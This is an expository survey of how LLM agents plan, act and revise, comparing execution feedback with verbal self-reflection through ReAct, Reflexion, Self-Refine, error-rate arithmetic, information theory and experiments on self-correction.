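# Execution Feedback and Language-Only Planning in Large Language Model Agents

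## How agents plan, act and revise

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. An agent runs such a model in a loop. A program gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model writes, and returns the results, repeating this until the model signals that the task is finished or the loop reaches a limit. People use agents to repair software, handle customer requests and look things up across many web pages. These jobs take many steps, and the first plan often contains a mistake.

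An agent can find flaws in its plan through execution feedback, which means acting and reading the result, such as a failing test, an error message or a database row. It can also use self-reflection, which means rereading its own plan or answer and criticising it in words, without any new observation. Many systems combine the two, and the names of well-known methods don't reliably indicate how much they use each.

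### The parts of an agent

In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Anthropic's developer guide, *Building effective agents*, adds that the model must decide what to do next; if a programmer has fixed the path in advance, Anthropic calls the system a workflow. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) list what the surrounding program, or harness, supplies: tools, memory, permission limits, validators, feedback channels, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code.

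The model cannot run anything itself. Instead, it writes a request, such as "run the tests in this folder", in an agreed format, and the harness executes it. This request is called a tool call. The harness adds the result, called an observation, to the context, which is the text the model reads before it writes again. The trajectory is the full record of reasoning, actions and observations on one task.

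*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) formally distinguishes acting from reflecting. At step t, the agent chooses an action a_t based on the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), a sequence of observations o and actions a. *ReAct* expands the set of possible actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of everything that can be written in language. An element of L is called a thought. A thought is added to the context, but the environment returns nothing in reply. A thought therefore adds only text that the model derived from the existing context, while an action in A also brings in a new observation from the environment. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, make the same distinction by splitting each step in two. The model first produces a reasoning trace given the history, then an external action given the history and the trace.

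### Four loops

The most rigid design separates planning from doing. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, gave a particularly clean version:

1. A Planner, which is a language model, writes every step before any tool runs. Where a step needs a result that does not exist yet, the Planner writes a placeholder such as #E1.
2. A Worker calls the tools and fills each placeholder with the real output.
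3. A Solver, again a language model, reads the steps and the outputs together and writes the answer.

One of Xu and colleagues' test questions is whether the Speaker of the US House is older this year than last year. A plan might be to find this year's Speaker in a supplied document (#E1), search the web for last year's (#E2), and compare their ages. If the search returns the wrong person, the comparison still goes ahead. Xu and colleagues improved results by prompting the Solver to use the evidence "with caution", but the Solver can only discount a bad search result, not request another search.

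Engineers call the wider family plan-then-execute. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe two optional parts: a Verifier that inspects the plan before anything runs, and a loop that writes a new plan after a failure. They also give a security reason to keep the plan fixed, since an attacker who plants instructions in a web page can corrupt the data that flows through a fixed plan but cannot add a step to it. Executors differ in how closely they follow the plan. In *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), the executor takes the planned actions and arguments strictly in order, and stops after 60 planned steps or 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In *Plan-and-Act* (2025), the plan for "follow the top contributor of this GitHub project" has two coarse steps, and the executor works out which link on the page to click.

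ReAct, short for "reason and act", moves planning inside the loop:

1. The model reads the task and everything in the context so far.
2. It writes a thought: a subgoal, a guess about where to look, a remark that the last search failed.
3. It writes one action.
4. The harness carries out the action and appends the observation.
5. The loop goes back to the first step, until the model writes a finishing action or runs out of steps.

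The loop of planning, acting and revising is now so ordinary that hardly anyone studies it. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,547 papers on long tasks and found only one about the loop itself.

The original ReAct results are dated but still cited. They came from PaLM-540B, a 2022 model, with a handful of examples in its prompt. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of 134 unseen games, against 45% for the best prompt that acted without thoughts. Both versions read every observation and only one wrote thoughts, so this comparison measures the benefit of adding written reasoning to feedback, not the benefit of feedback itself. Measuring the latter requires comparing ReAct with reasoning that uses no tools. Yao and colleagues got mixed results from that comparison: ReAct scored 60.9% against 56.3% on a fact-checking set, but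 27.4% against 29.4% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia passages. The ALFWorld gain is also disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes it to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test tasks, and finds no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions as such.

Yao and colleagues also read 200 HotpotQA trajectories by hand, half from ReAct and half from tool-free reasoning. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the wrong answers from tool-free reasoning and none of those from ReAct. Reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating the same thought and action, accounted for 47% of ReAct's wrong answers, and searches that returned nothing useful accounted for another 23%.

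Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, did without the environment. One model plays every part:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The same model, under a second prompt, writes feedback on the draft. The prompt asks for feedback that names a specific passage and a concrete change.
3. If the feedback contains a signal to stop, or the rounds have run out, the loop ends. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four.
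4. Otherwise the model rewrites the draft, with all earlier drafts and feedback in view, and goes back to the second step.

In one example, the draft code adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The feedback is that this is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. The rewrite uses the formula, and nobody runs the code at any stage.

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a loop around whole attempts:

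1. An Actor attempts the task, in one go or as a ReAct agent.
2. An Evaluator scores the attempt.
3. If the score is a pass, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise a language model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson about what went wrong.
5. The lesson goes into a memory that holds one to three of them, and the Actor tries again with the memory in its context.

One of their ALFWorld runs shows the idea working well. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug at desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and twice tried to use the lamp there. The game returned "Nothing happens" both times, and the attempt failed. The model then wrote a lesson saying that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should have looked for the lamp first. On the second attempt, the agent completed the task in three actions.

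### Two questions that sort the loops

The source and timing of the signal that prompts a revision distinguish these designs better than their names do. The signal can come from the model or from something outside it, and designs differ in when the agent reads it.

| Loop | Source of the signal | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan once and execute (ReWOO) | None; tool results reach only the final answer | Never, as far as the plan is concerned |
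| Plan, execute, replan on failure | Tools or environment | Only on failure |
| ReAct | Tools or environment | After every action |
| Self-Refine | The same model | After every draft |
| Reflexion | Mostly a test, a grader or a fixed rule; the model adds a diagnosis | Between attempts |

Some systems fall between the categories in the table. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an agent that writes a full plan, then rewrites only the remaining steps as observations arrive. A Reflexion variant in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) scores the record after each action instead of after each attempt.

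If a second model with a different prompt reviews the plan before the first action, but reads the same text as the planner and runs nothing, it has no observation that the planner lacked. Its review therefore still counts as verbal in this classification, even though it comes from a separate call outside the planner. A review by a model that reads a test log does not, because the log provides a new observation. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between self-critique and what it calls externally grounded critique. According to the paper, self-critique typically fails when the critic shares the writer's blind spots and misses the error, while externally grounded critique typically fails when the model blames the wrong cause despite having an accurate error trace.

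### What prompted the revisions in Reflexion

The same survey repeats a common misreading of the Reflexion paper by attributing the method's 91% score on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, to "verbal self-reflection alone".

For the programming tasks, Shinn and colleagues had the model write unit tests, small programs that call a function and compare its output with an expected value. The harness discarded tests with invalid syntax, kept up to six, and ran them against the draft. If a test failed, the model wrote down a lesson and then a new draft, and the loop ended when a draft passed all the tests. For HotpotQA, the environment compared each answer with the reference answer and returned right or wrong. The model never saw the reference answer, but it knew when to try again, which an agent answering a real user's question normally would not. For ALFWorld, a hand-written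 rule counted an attempt as failed if the agent got the same response to the same action for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions. With that rule, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks over a series of trials. Shinn and colleagues also tried a language model as the judge in ALFWorld, which is closer to self-evaluation, although that judge could still use the game's responses recorded in the trajectory.

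The "self-reflection" in Reflexion is mostly a written diagnosis of a failure that something else detected. The paper tests how much the diagnosis and the failure detection each contribute, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 68% with both tests and reflection, 60% with tests but no reflection, and 52% with reflection but no tests. Eight points is only four problems, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent being unable to tell, without tests, that a draft was already correct, so it kept revising and damaged working code. Finding out whether verbal review helps in general would require experiments designed to test that.

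### One bug, two kinds of review

An invented example makes the division of labour concrete. An agent has to write a function that decides whether one software version is newer than another, and its draft is this:

```python
import re

def parts(v):
    return [int(p) if p.isdigit() else p for p in re.split("[.-]", v)]

def newer(a, b):
    return parts(a) > parts(b)
```

The code splits each version string at dots and hyphens, turns digits into numbers, and compares the two lists from the left. It correctly ranks 1.10.0 above 1.9.0, which a plain text comparison would get wrong. But 1.0.0-alpha becomes [1, 0, 0, "alpha"] and 1.0.0 becomes [1, 0, 0]. Python ranks the longer list higher when the shorter one matches its beginning, so the function treats the alpha as newer than the finished release. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a published convention for version numbers, ranks a pre-release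 below the associated normal version.

In a Self-Refine loop, the model now rereads the draft and writes feedback. It may well catch the bug, since the code is in its context and its training data probably covered both the rule about pre-releases and Python's treatment of lists. To do so, it has to think of trying a version with a suffix, recall the rule, and trace the comparison in text without a mistake. It may just as easily approve the handling of 1.10.0, ask for a comment line, and stop. Both reviews can sound equally confident, and the loop has no check to show which is correct. Madaan and colleagues found this problem in school mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

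Suppose an agent in a ReAct loop runs a test suite and one test fails. The observation contains an input, `newer("1.0.0-alpha", "1.0.0")`, an expected value, `False`, and an observed value, `True`. The input identifies a failing case among the unlimited number a reviewer might have tried. The observed value is what the program actually returned, and it refutes any argument in the agent's context that the code works. The expected value records what somebody wanted the function to do, which cannot be determined from the code alone.

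The failing test doesn't show the cause, so the model still has to reason about it in its thoughts. It might write that the suffix is probably at fault, print and inspect the lists that `parts` returns for both versions, and change the comparison to check the numbers first and, if they tie, rank a version without a suffix higher. Under Reflexion, the same failure would end the attempt, and the model would carry a sentence such as "a hyphen marks a pre-release, which ranks below the release" into the next draft.

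The diagnosis can also be wrong in a way that the test does not catch. If the model decides to cut off everything after the hyphen, both versions become [1, 0, 0], the function returns `False`, and the test passes. But with the arguments swapped, `newer("1.0.0", "1.0.0-alpha")` also returns `False`, when it should return `True`. The test itself could also be wrong. If the model had written it under the same misunderstanding that produced the bug, the expected value would have been `True` from the start, and the test would have passed on broken code.

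### How researchers score the loops

The basic measure is the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's final result passes a check. Programming benchmarks usually report it as pass@1, which allows one submission per task. Reflexion qualifies for pass@1 even though it writes several drafts, because it checks them against tests it wrote itself.

An agent's final result is normally scored with hidden tests, which the agent never sees. They have to stay hidden because an agent can pass the tests it sees without solving the problem, as the hyphen-cutting repair shows. Shinn and colleagues measured how often this happened to Reflexion. On HumanEval, code that passed the model's own tests was wrong 1.4% of the time. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the figure was 16.3%, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% of a single GPT-4 draft. Hidden tests can also miss errors. Chen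 and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, in which 31.08% of the successful patches had passed only because the tests were too weak.

Many headline comparisons lack a matched budget, which gives every method the same number of tokens or attempts. Reflexion scored 91% on HumanEval and GPT-4 scored 80%, but GPT-4 had only one draft per problem, while Reflexion could test and rewrite its code. Reflexion's ALFWorld comparison is fairer because the baseline agent also started over whenever the rule declared a failure. The baseline's retries were blind, meaning it took no lesson from the failed attempt, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials.

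Counting attempts does not settle the question either, because some attempts use far more tokens than others. A ReAct agent rereads its whole history before each action. If a task takes k steps of m tokens each, rereading the earlier steps adds up to m·k(k−1)/2 tokens, whereas ReWOO's Solver reads each step once, for m·k. At ten steps, that is 45m against 10m, excluding the instructions and examples, which ReAct also resends on every call. Xu and colleagues found that, on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, ReAct used 9,795 tokens per question, almost five times ReWOO's 1,986, with an accuracy of 40.8% against ReWOO's 42.4%.

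## What probability and information theory say about revision

Reading results and reviewing drafts both use tokens. Whether that use is justified depends on how often a review corrects a wrong step and how often it introduces an error into a correct one. The second rate is easy to overlook, but it is usually the deciding factor for an agent that is already good.

### The arithmetic of one review per step

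Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent succeeds with probability p^n. At p = 0.95 and n = 20, that is 36%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve this formula for the task length H at which success falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up. With s = 0.5, H is 14 steps at p = 0.95, 69 at p = 0.99 and 139 at p = 0.995. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

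Now add one review after each step. The reviewer could be a test suite or the model itself. It notices a wrong step with probability d (detection), and the revision that follows fixes the step with probability r (repair). It also objects to a right step with probability f (false alarm), and the revision that follows breaks the step with probability h (harm). Wrong steps make up a share 1 − p of the total, so repairs add (1 − p)dr to the accuracy. Right steps make up a share p, so needless revisions take away pfh:

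p′ = p + (1 − p)dr − pfh

The review helps only if (1 − p)dr > pfh. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)fh gives dr/(fh) > p/(1 − p), where the right-hand side is the odds that the step was right before review. Those odds are 3 to 1 at p = 0.75 and 19 to 1 at p = 0.95. The threshold rises as the agent improves because there are fewer wrong steps to fix and more right steps that the review could make wrong.

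| Review after each step (p = 0.95) | d | r | f | h | p′ | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0.950 | 36% |
| Accurate check | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | – | 0.986 | 75% |
| Weak self-review | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.934 | 25% |

These rates are illustrative, and the last column assumes independent steps. The weak self-review does more harm than good, even though it objects to only one right step in twenty and breaks only half of those. Those errors lower accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points per step, while its repairs raise it by 0.75. At this level of accuracy, it would need a false alarm rate below 1.6% to break even. The same reviewer would raise a weaker agent's accuracy from p = 0.7 to about 0.73.

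In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule repeatedly and found that accuracy converges to a limit that doesn't depend on where it started, so more rounds can't make up for a bad review. In the notation used here, the limit is dr/(dr + fh), which is 86% for the weak self-review. Repeating that review raises the accuracy of an agent that starts at 70% towards the limit, but lowers the accuracy of one that starts at 95%. The paper's predicted curves fitted five rounds of self-correction well on eight models.

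With f = 0 the ceiling is 100%, but the derivation assumes that every round has a fresh chance to catch each error. A test suite that missed a bug the first time will miss it again unless the code or tests change. If the accurate check in the table can never detect a tenth of the errors, unlimited rounds raise p′ to at most 0.995 and the 20-step success rate to about 90%.

### Rates that researchers have measured

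*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses the two products directly, calling them the correction rate (dr) and the corruption rate (fh). If someone has recorded whether each answer was right before and after the review, the formula is exact and needs no assumptions. At p = 0.95, even a 100% correction rate cannot make up for a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often open-weight models corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones when they revised without new evidence. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. On the yes/no reading questions of BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% and spoiled only 5.4%, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The small model had started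 with 17.4% of its answers right, so correcting 4% of its wrong answers would have been enough to keep its accuracy from falling. The large model had started at 89.3% and would have had to correct 45.6%.

In *Confidence v.s. Critique* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.6% to 92.1% after it reviewed its answers. It corrected 23.9% of its errors and spoiled just 3.2% of its right answers, but it had far more right answers to spoil than errors to correct. Qwen-Max corrected only 11.5% of its errors but spoiled almost none of its right answers, and its accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.4%. Asking for a tougher review does not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for mistakes, the share of errors it corrected on GSM8K rose by three percentage points, while the share of right answers it spoiled rose by fourteen.

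The rates also depend on what else is in the context. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution from Mistral for each of 500 arithmetic problems, and Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a separate experiment on 357 Python programs that had already passed their tests, revision broke 28 programs without a helper text and 100 with one written by another model. So a designer can't measure a model's rates once and reuse them in a different loop.

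All these figures come from single questions, not from steps inside an agent's task. They also combine skills that can fail separately. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) distinguishes detecting an error, locating it, and correcting it; the r in the formula covers the last two. The same paper proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct. If so, d and r fall as p rises, and the changes on both sides of the inequality make it harder for a good agent to break even.

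### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the independence assumption directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the prompt gave a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, only carrying out these steps. A turn counted as right if the model updated the total correctly, even from a wrong starting total, so an early error did not automatically make later turns wrong.

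Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, was almost perfect on the first turn, but more than half its runs contained an error within 15 turns. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been about 95.5% on every turn, including the first, so it must have fallen over later turns.

The fall in accuracy could come from the longer context or from the model's own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by writing the history themselves, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than on turn 1, which is the effect of length. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled a long error-free history almost perfectly, but wrong totals still lowered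 their accuracy. Because the experimenters chose how many errors to include, harder tasks can't explain the result.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier total was wrong, possibly because their reasoning never referred back to the earlier answers. This result is encouraging because agents now commonly run on models of this type, but an agent repairing software can't ignore its earlier work as easily as a model adding one more number.

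Evidence from agents that use tools points the same way as the original effect, though most of it is weaker. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in repeated runs of Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, a call that departed from the usual route was associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance that the next call would too, with model and task held fixed. It also reports that GPT-4's edits in SWE-agent, a software repair agent, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. These SWE-agent figures are hard to interpret because a difficult file can cause both the first failure and the next. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserting blocks of text into the context damaged a counter the model had to keep up to date far more than it damaged the processing within each step,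 a difference that a single p per step cannot represent.

Sinha and colleagues also tried self-review, telling the model to recheck its last total on every turn before adding the new number. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the rechecking filled their context sooner, and their performance then collapsed faster. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recheck. Deleting older turns from the context worked better. Deletion suits this task, where only the latest total matters, but would be dangerous in one where an early instruction still applies.

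Dependence between steps changes what a review is worth. If an error left in the context makes later errors more likely, an early repair protects more than one step, and a false alarm that introduces an error does more damage than the formula charges for it. On the other hand, p^n is too gloomy in treating every error as fatal. Wang and colleagues replace it with a model of three states:

- A clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03 per step.
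- A contaminated run fails for good with probability 0.05 per step.
- A contaminated run can also return to clean, at a recovery rate that depends on whether the agent notices.

About 10% of runs survive 100 steps with no recovery, compared with about 60% at a recovery rate of 0.25 per step. These parameters are illustrative too, but a model with recovery is closer to how agents work than one in which the first error is fatal. An agent that has edited the wrong file usually has several steps left in which a test or an error message could reveal the mistake.

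### What rereading cannot add

So far a test suite and a self-review differ only in their rates. Information theory offers a reason to expect better rates from the test suite. The key quantity is mutual information, I(U; V), the number of bits by which knowing V reduces uncertainty about U. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, apply it to a model that reviews its own draft. Let A* be the correct answer, Θ the model's weights, X the prompt, A the draft and R the review. Whatever the draft and the review contain about the correct answer has to come through the weights and the prompt, which gives a chain:

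A* → (Θ, X) → A → R

A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then applies:

I(A*; R) ≤ I(A*; (Θ, X))

To prove this, we can split the information that the weights, prompt and review jointly give about A* in two ways. First, it equals the information from the weights and prompt, plus whatever the review adds once those are known. The review adds nothing, because the model produced it from the weights, the prompt and some random sampling. Second, the same total equals the information from the review alone, plus a remainder that can't be negative. The review therefore gives no more information about A* than the weights and prompt do. The same argument holds if the reviewer also rereads the prompt or writes ten reviews instead of one.

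Li and Shi write an observation as E = g(A, world), where E is the result returned when something outside the model acts on the draft A. Because E depends on the world as well as the draft, the review and the observation together can carry more information about A* than the weights and the prompt did.

Suppose the request for the version-comparison function never mentions pre-releases, and half of all teams would want 1.0.0 to count as newer than 1.0.0-alpha, while half would want the suffix ignored. The request is then missing one bit of information, and the model has to guess no matter how many times it rereads the request. A single test that expects `newer("1.0.0", "1.0.0-alpha")` to return `True` provides that bit.

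The theorem doesn't guarantee that an observation will be useful. A linter, which inspects source code without running it, returns a real observation, but its report doesn't help with an error that appears only when the code runs. Li and Shi call this limit coverage, and their experiments vary it.

Repeated sampling is also limited, because even a perfect judge can only choose from the drafts the model has written. If a share q of the model's drafts are correct, the probability that N independent drafts include at least one correct one is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q = 0.001 and N = 20, that is about 2%. Retrying without feedback doesn't change q, but adding a failed test result to the context can raise it for the next draft.

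### When the answer is already in the prompt

Li and Shi caution that the inequality limits information, not the quality of the result. Their own summary, that a model can't learn anything new from rereading its output, is stronger than what the theorem proves. In a sudoku, for example, the clues determine every cell, so someone who has read them has no uncertainty left in the mathematical sense. I(A*; X) is already at its maximum and the inequality rules out nothing, but the solver still has to do the computation to find the answer.

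Ordinary information theory can't express that lack, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop the assumption. They restrict the observer to a family V of prediction methods, and define the remaining uncertainty about Y given X as the lowest average error that any method in V can reach:

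H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over f in V, of the average of −log f[X](Y)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that method f, having seen X, gives to the true value of Y. Usable information, I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X), is how much H_V falls when the method sees X. If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information, but if V is limited, the data-processing inequality can fail. Their example is an encrypted message. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computation could recover the text, so the encrypted and decrypted versions carry the same information in the ordinary sense. But a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted version and a great deal from the decrypted one, so decryption creates usable information without any new observation. Whether computation adds information therefore depends on who uses the result, a point that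 *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) also makes.

Language models are limited observers in this sense. In another of Sinha and colleagues' tests, models had to add up a list of dictionary values in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, its thinking version, managed over 100. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried in 2025, managed 2,176. The prompt always contained everything needed, so the added reasoning brought in no outside information, yet it greatly improved the results. The models reasoned before answering and did not review a finished answer, but a review is also extra computation, and the inequality is no reason to dismiss it.

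*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) defines the gain from a revision as I(y*; ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ | x, ŷ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾), the information that the new answer ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ carries about the target y*, given the question x and the previous answer. The paper predicts that revision can't reduce uncertainty about the target without outside information. However, the quantity it estimates can be negative, while conditional mutual information can't. Tao and colleagues run the model ten times for each round and compute the change in the logarithm of the share of correct answers. If eight runs in ten are right before the revision and six after it, the "gain" is −0.42 bits. They acknowledge that this measure restates accuracy and isn't independent evidence.

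Their estimate is a cross-entropy, which is the sum of the uncertainty that remains given the available information and a penalty for how far the model's probabilities are from the best that information allows. The data-processing inequality constrains only the uncertainty. On a mathematics question with a fixed answer, that uncertainty is zero, so the whole score is penalty. More computation can reduce the penalty, but whether self-reflection does so is an empirical question.

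Execution can also supply computation. The original draft of the version-comparison function would fail the pre-release test by returning `False`. That result follows from the rules of Python and code already in the model's context, so strictly speaking it adds no information. But the interpreter computes it correctly, while the model might make a mistake. Running code therefore has an advantage over rereading it even on tasks where the prompt specifies everything.

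### When checking is easier than producing

Self-reflection is most likely to help when checking an answer is easier than finding it. A finished sudoku needs 27 checks, one for each row, column and box, however long it took to solve. Similarly, recovering two large primes from their product is much slower than multiplying them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues connect this asymmetry to one-way functions, which are easy to compute and, cryptographers assume, infeasible to reverse. If h is such a function, an observer limited to fast methods gets far more usable information about h(x) from x than about x from h(x). A model that has guessed x can therefore test the guess by computing h(x) and comparing the result with the known value.

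Even a short check can go wrong, because errors compound in reviews too. Suppose the model makes each of the 27 sudoku checks with 99.9% reliability, and any slip on a correct grid raises a false alarm. The false-alarm rate f is then about 2.7%. With the accurate check's d and r from the table and h = 0.5, review raises a step's success probability from p = 0.95 to 0.973. Twenty such steps succeed 58% of the time without any observation, well above the 36% without review. An exact program making the same 27 checks would reduce f to zero and bring the success rate back to 75%.

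Other tasks offer no such shortcut. The only way to check a running total is to add the numbers again, and the models that tried made new mistakes. Omissions are hard to check for a similar reason, since confirming that a search has found every relevant document means searching again. For program code, the asymmetry favours the critic only in showing that code is wrong. One failing input is enough to do that, while proving a function right means covering every input. A test with correct expected values therefore rarely rejects good code but can easily pass bad code. In the formula, f is low and d depends on the choice of tests. A model criticising the same code in words has no such protection against false alarms, unless it correctly traces a failing input.

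## Experiments on self-reflection without new evidence

Testing whether a model gains from rereading its own work requires withholding every outside signal between the draft and the revision. Several early experiments that reported gains did not do this. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced those gains to the kind of stopping rule that Reflexion used on HotpotQA, which ended the loop as soon as an answer matched the reference. The model therefore never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, so the false alarm rate f in the review formula was zero.

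Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 answer a question, review its answer, and answer again with the review in its context, for up to two rounds. They tested this loop with and without a rule that checked each answer against the correct one and stopped when they matched. With the rule, accuracy rose from 49% to 59% on 100 HotpotQA questions and from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K. Without it, HotpotQA accuracy was 49% after one round and 43% after two, and GSM8K accuracy fell to 89.0%.

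The largest gain under the rule is weak evidence for reflection. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. A model that guessed at random among the untried options would correct half its errors in two rounds and reach 87.9%. Without the rule, two rounds of review lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy to 41.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them.

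Accuracy also fell under all three wordings of the review prompt tested on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, though some of the drops for GPT-4 Turbo were tiny (half a point is one question in 200).

Two other published gains disappeared under a fairer comparison. The first was from multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The second was from Self-Refine, on a task that asks for a text containing a given list of concepts, where the review prompt stated the requirements more fully than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved those requirements into the first prompt, a single draft scored 81.8%, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1%.

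### Models that review their own plans

Planning puzzles leave more room for improvement than school mathematics, and a program can check any proposed plan exactly. In Blocksworld, a hand must rearrange stacks of blocks into a required order. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 100 such problems. Its first plans were valid 40% of the time. When a second GPT-4 prompt criticised each plan, for up to 15 rounds, 55% of the final plans were valid. The share was 88% when the critic was instead VAL, a program that simulates the plan and reports the first impossible action.

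Self-critique helped here, although some of the 15-point gain may reflect the extra attempts. GPT-4 also approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, so a user could not rely on its approval.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to the Game of 24, graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. The Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring requires that no two linked points share a colour, and Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and objects. They also added blind retries, which continued until the outside verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

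| Task (100 problems each) | One attempt | Self-critique | Verifier reports first error | Verifier with 15 blind retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

The collapse in graph colouring happened because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its judgement, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing links that were not in the graph. After a rejection, the loop kept revising until it timed out with a worse answer.

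Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism hardly matters, and that the gains come from making many guesses and checking them with a reliable verifier. The graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld results fit that conclusion, but the Blocksworld results don't. Accuracy there was 60% when the verifier reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it identified the first error. An explanation may be more useful to a model that can already partly solve the task, though one puzzle isn't enough to establish that.

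GPT-4 looks like a much better critic of Blocksworld plans in this second study, where it approved only 64 of 345 invalid plans. The two figures are less contradictory than they seem, because a loop that stops at the first approval gives the critic another chance to make a mistake in every round. If the reviews were independent, a critic that wrongly approved 18.6% of invalid plans would approve at least one in a run of 15 about 95% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues measured only the final plans.

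The best evidence for purely verbal review is a later result on the same puzzle. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) prompted the critic to carry out VAL's checks in text. For each action, the model copied the preconditions from the rules, decided whether they held, and wrote down the resulting state. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 49.8% to 85.5% on problems with three to five blocks, and to 89.3% when each plan was judged by a vote across five reviews. Replacing the critic with VAL gave 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5%, and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%.

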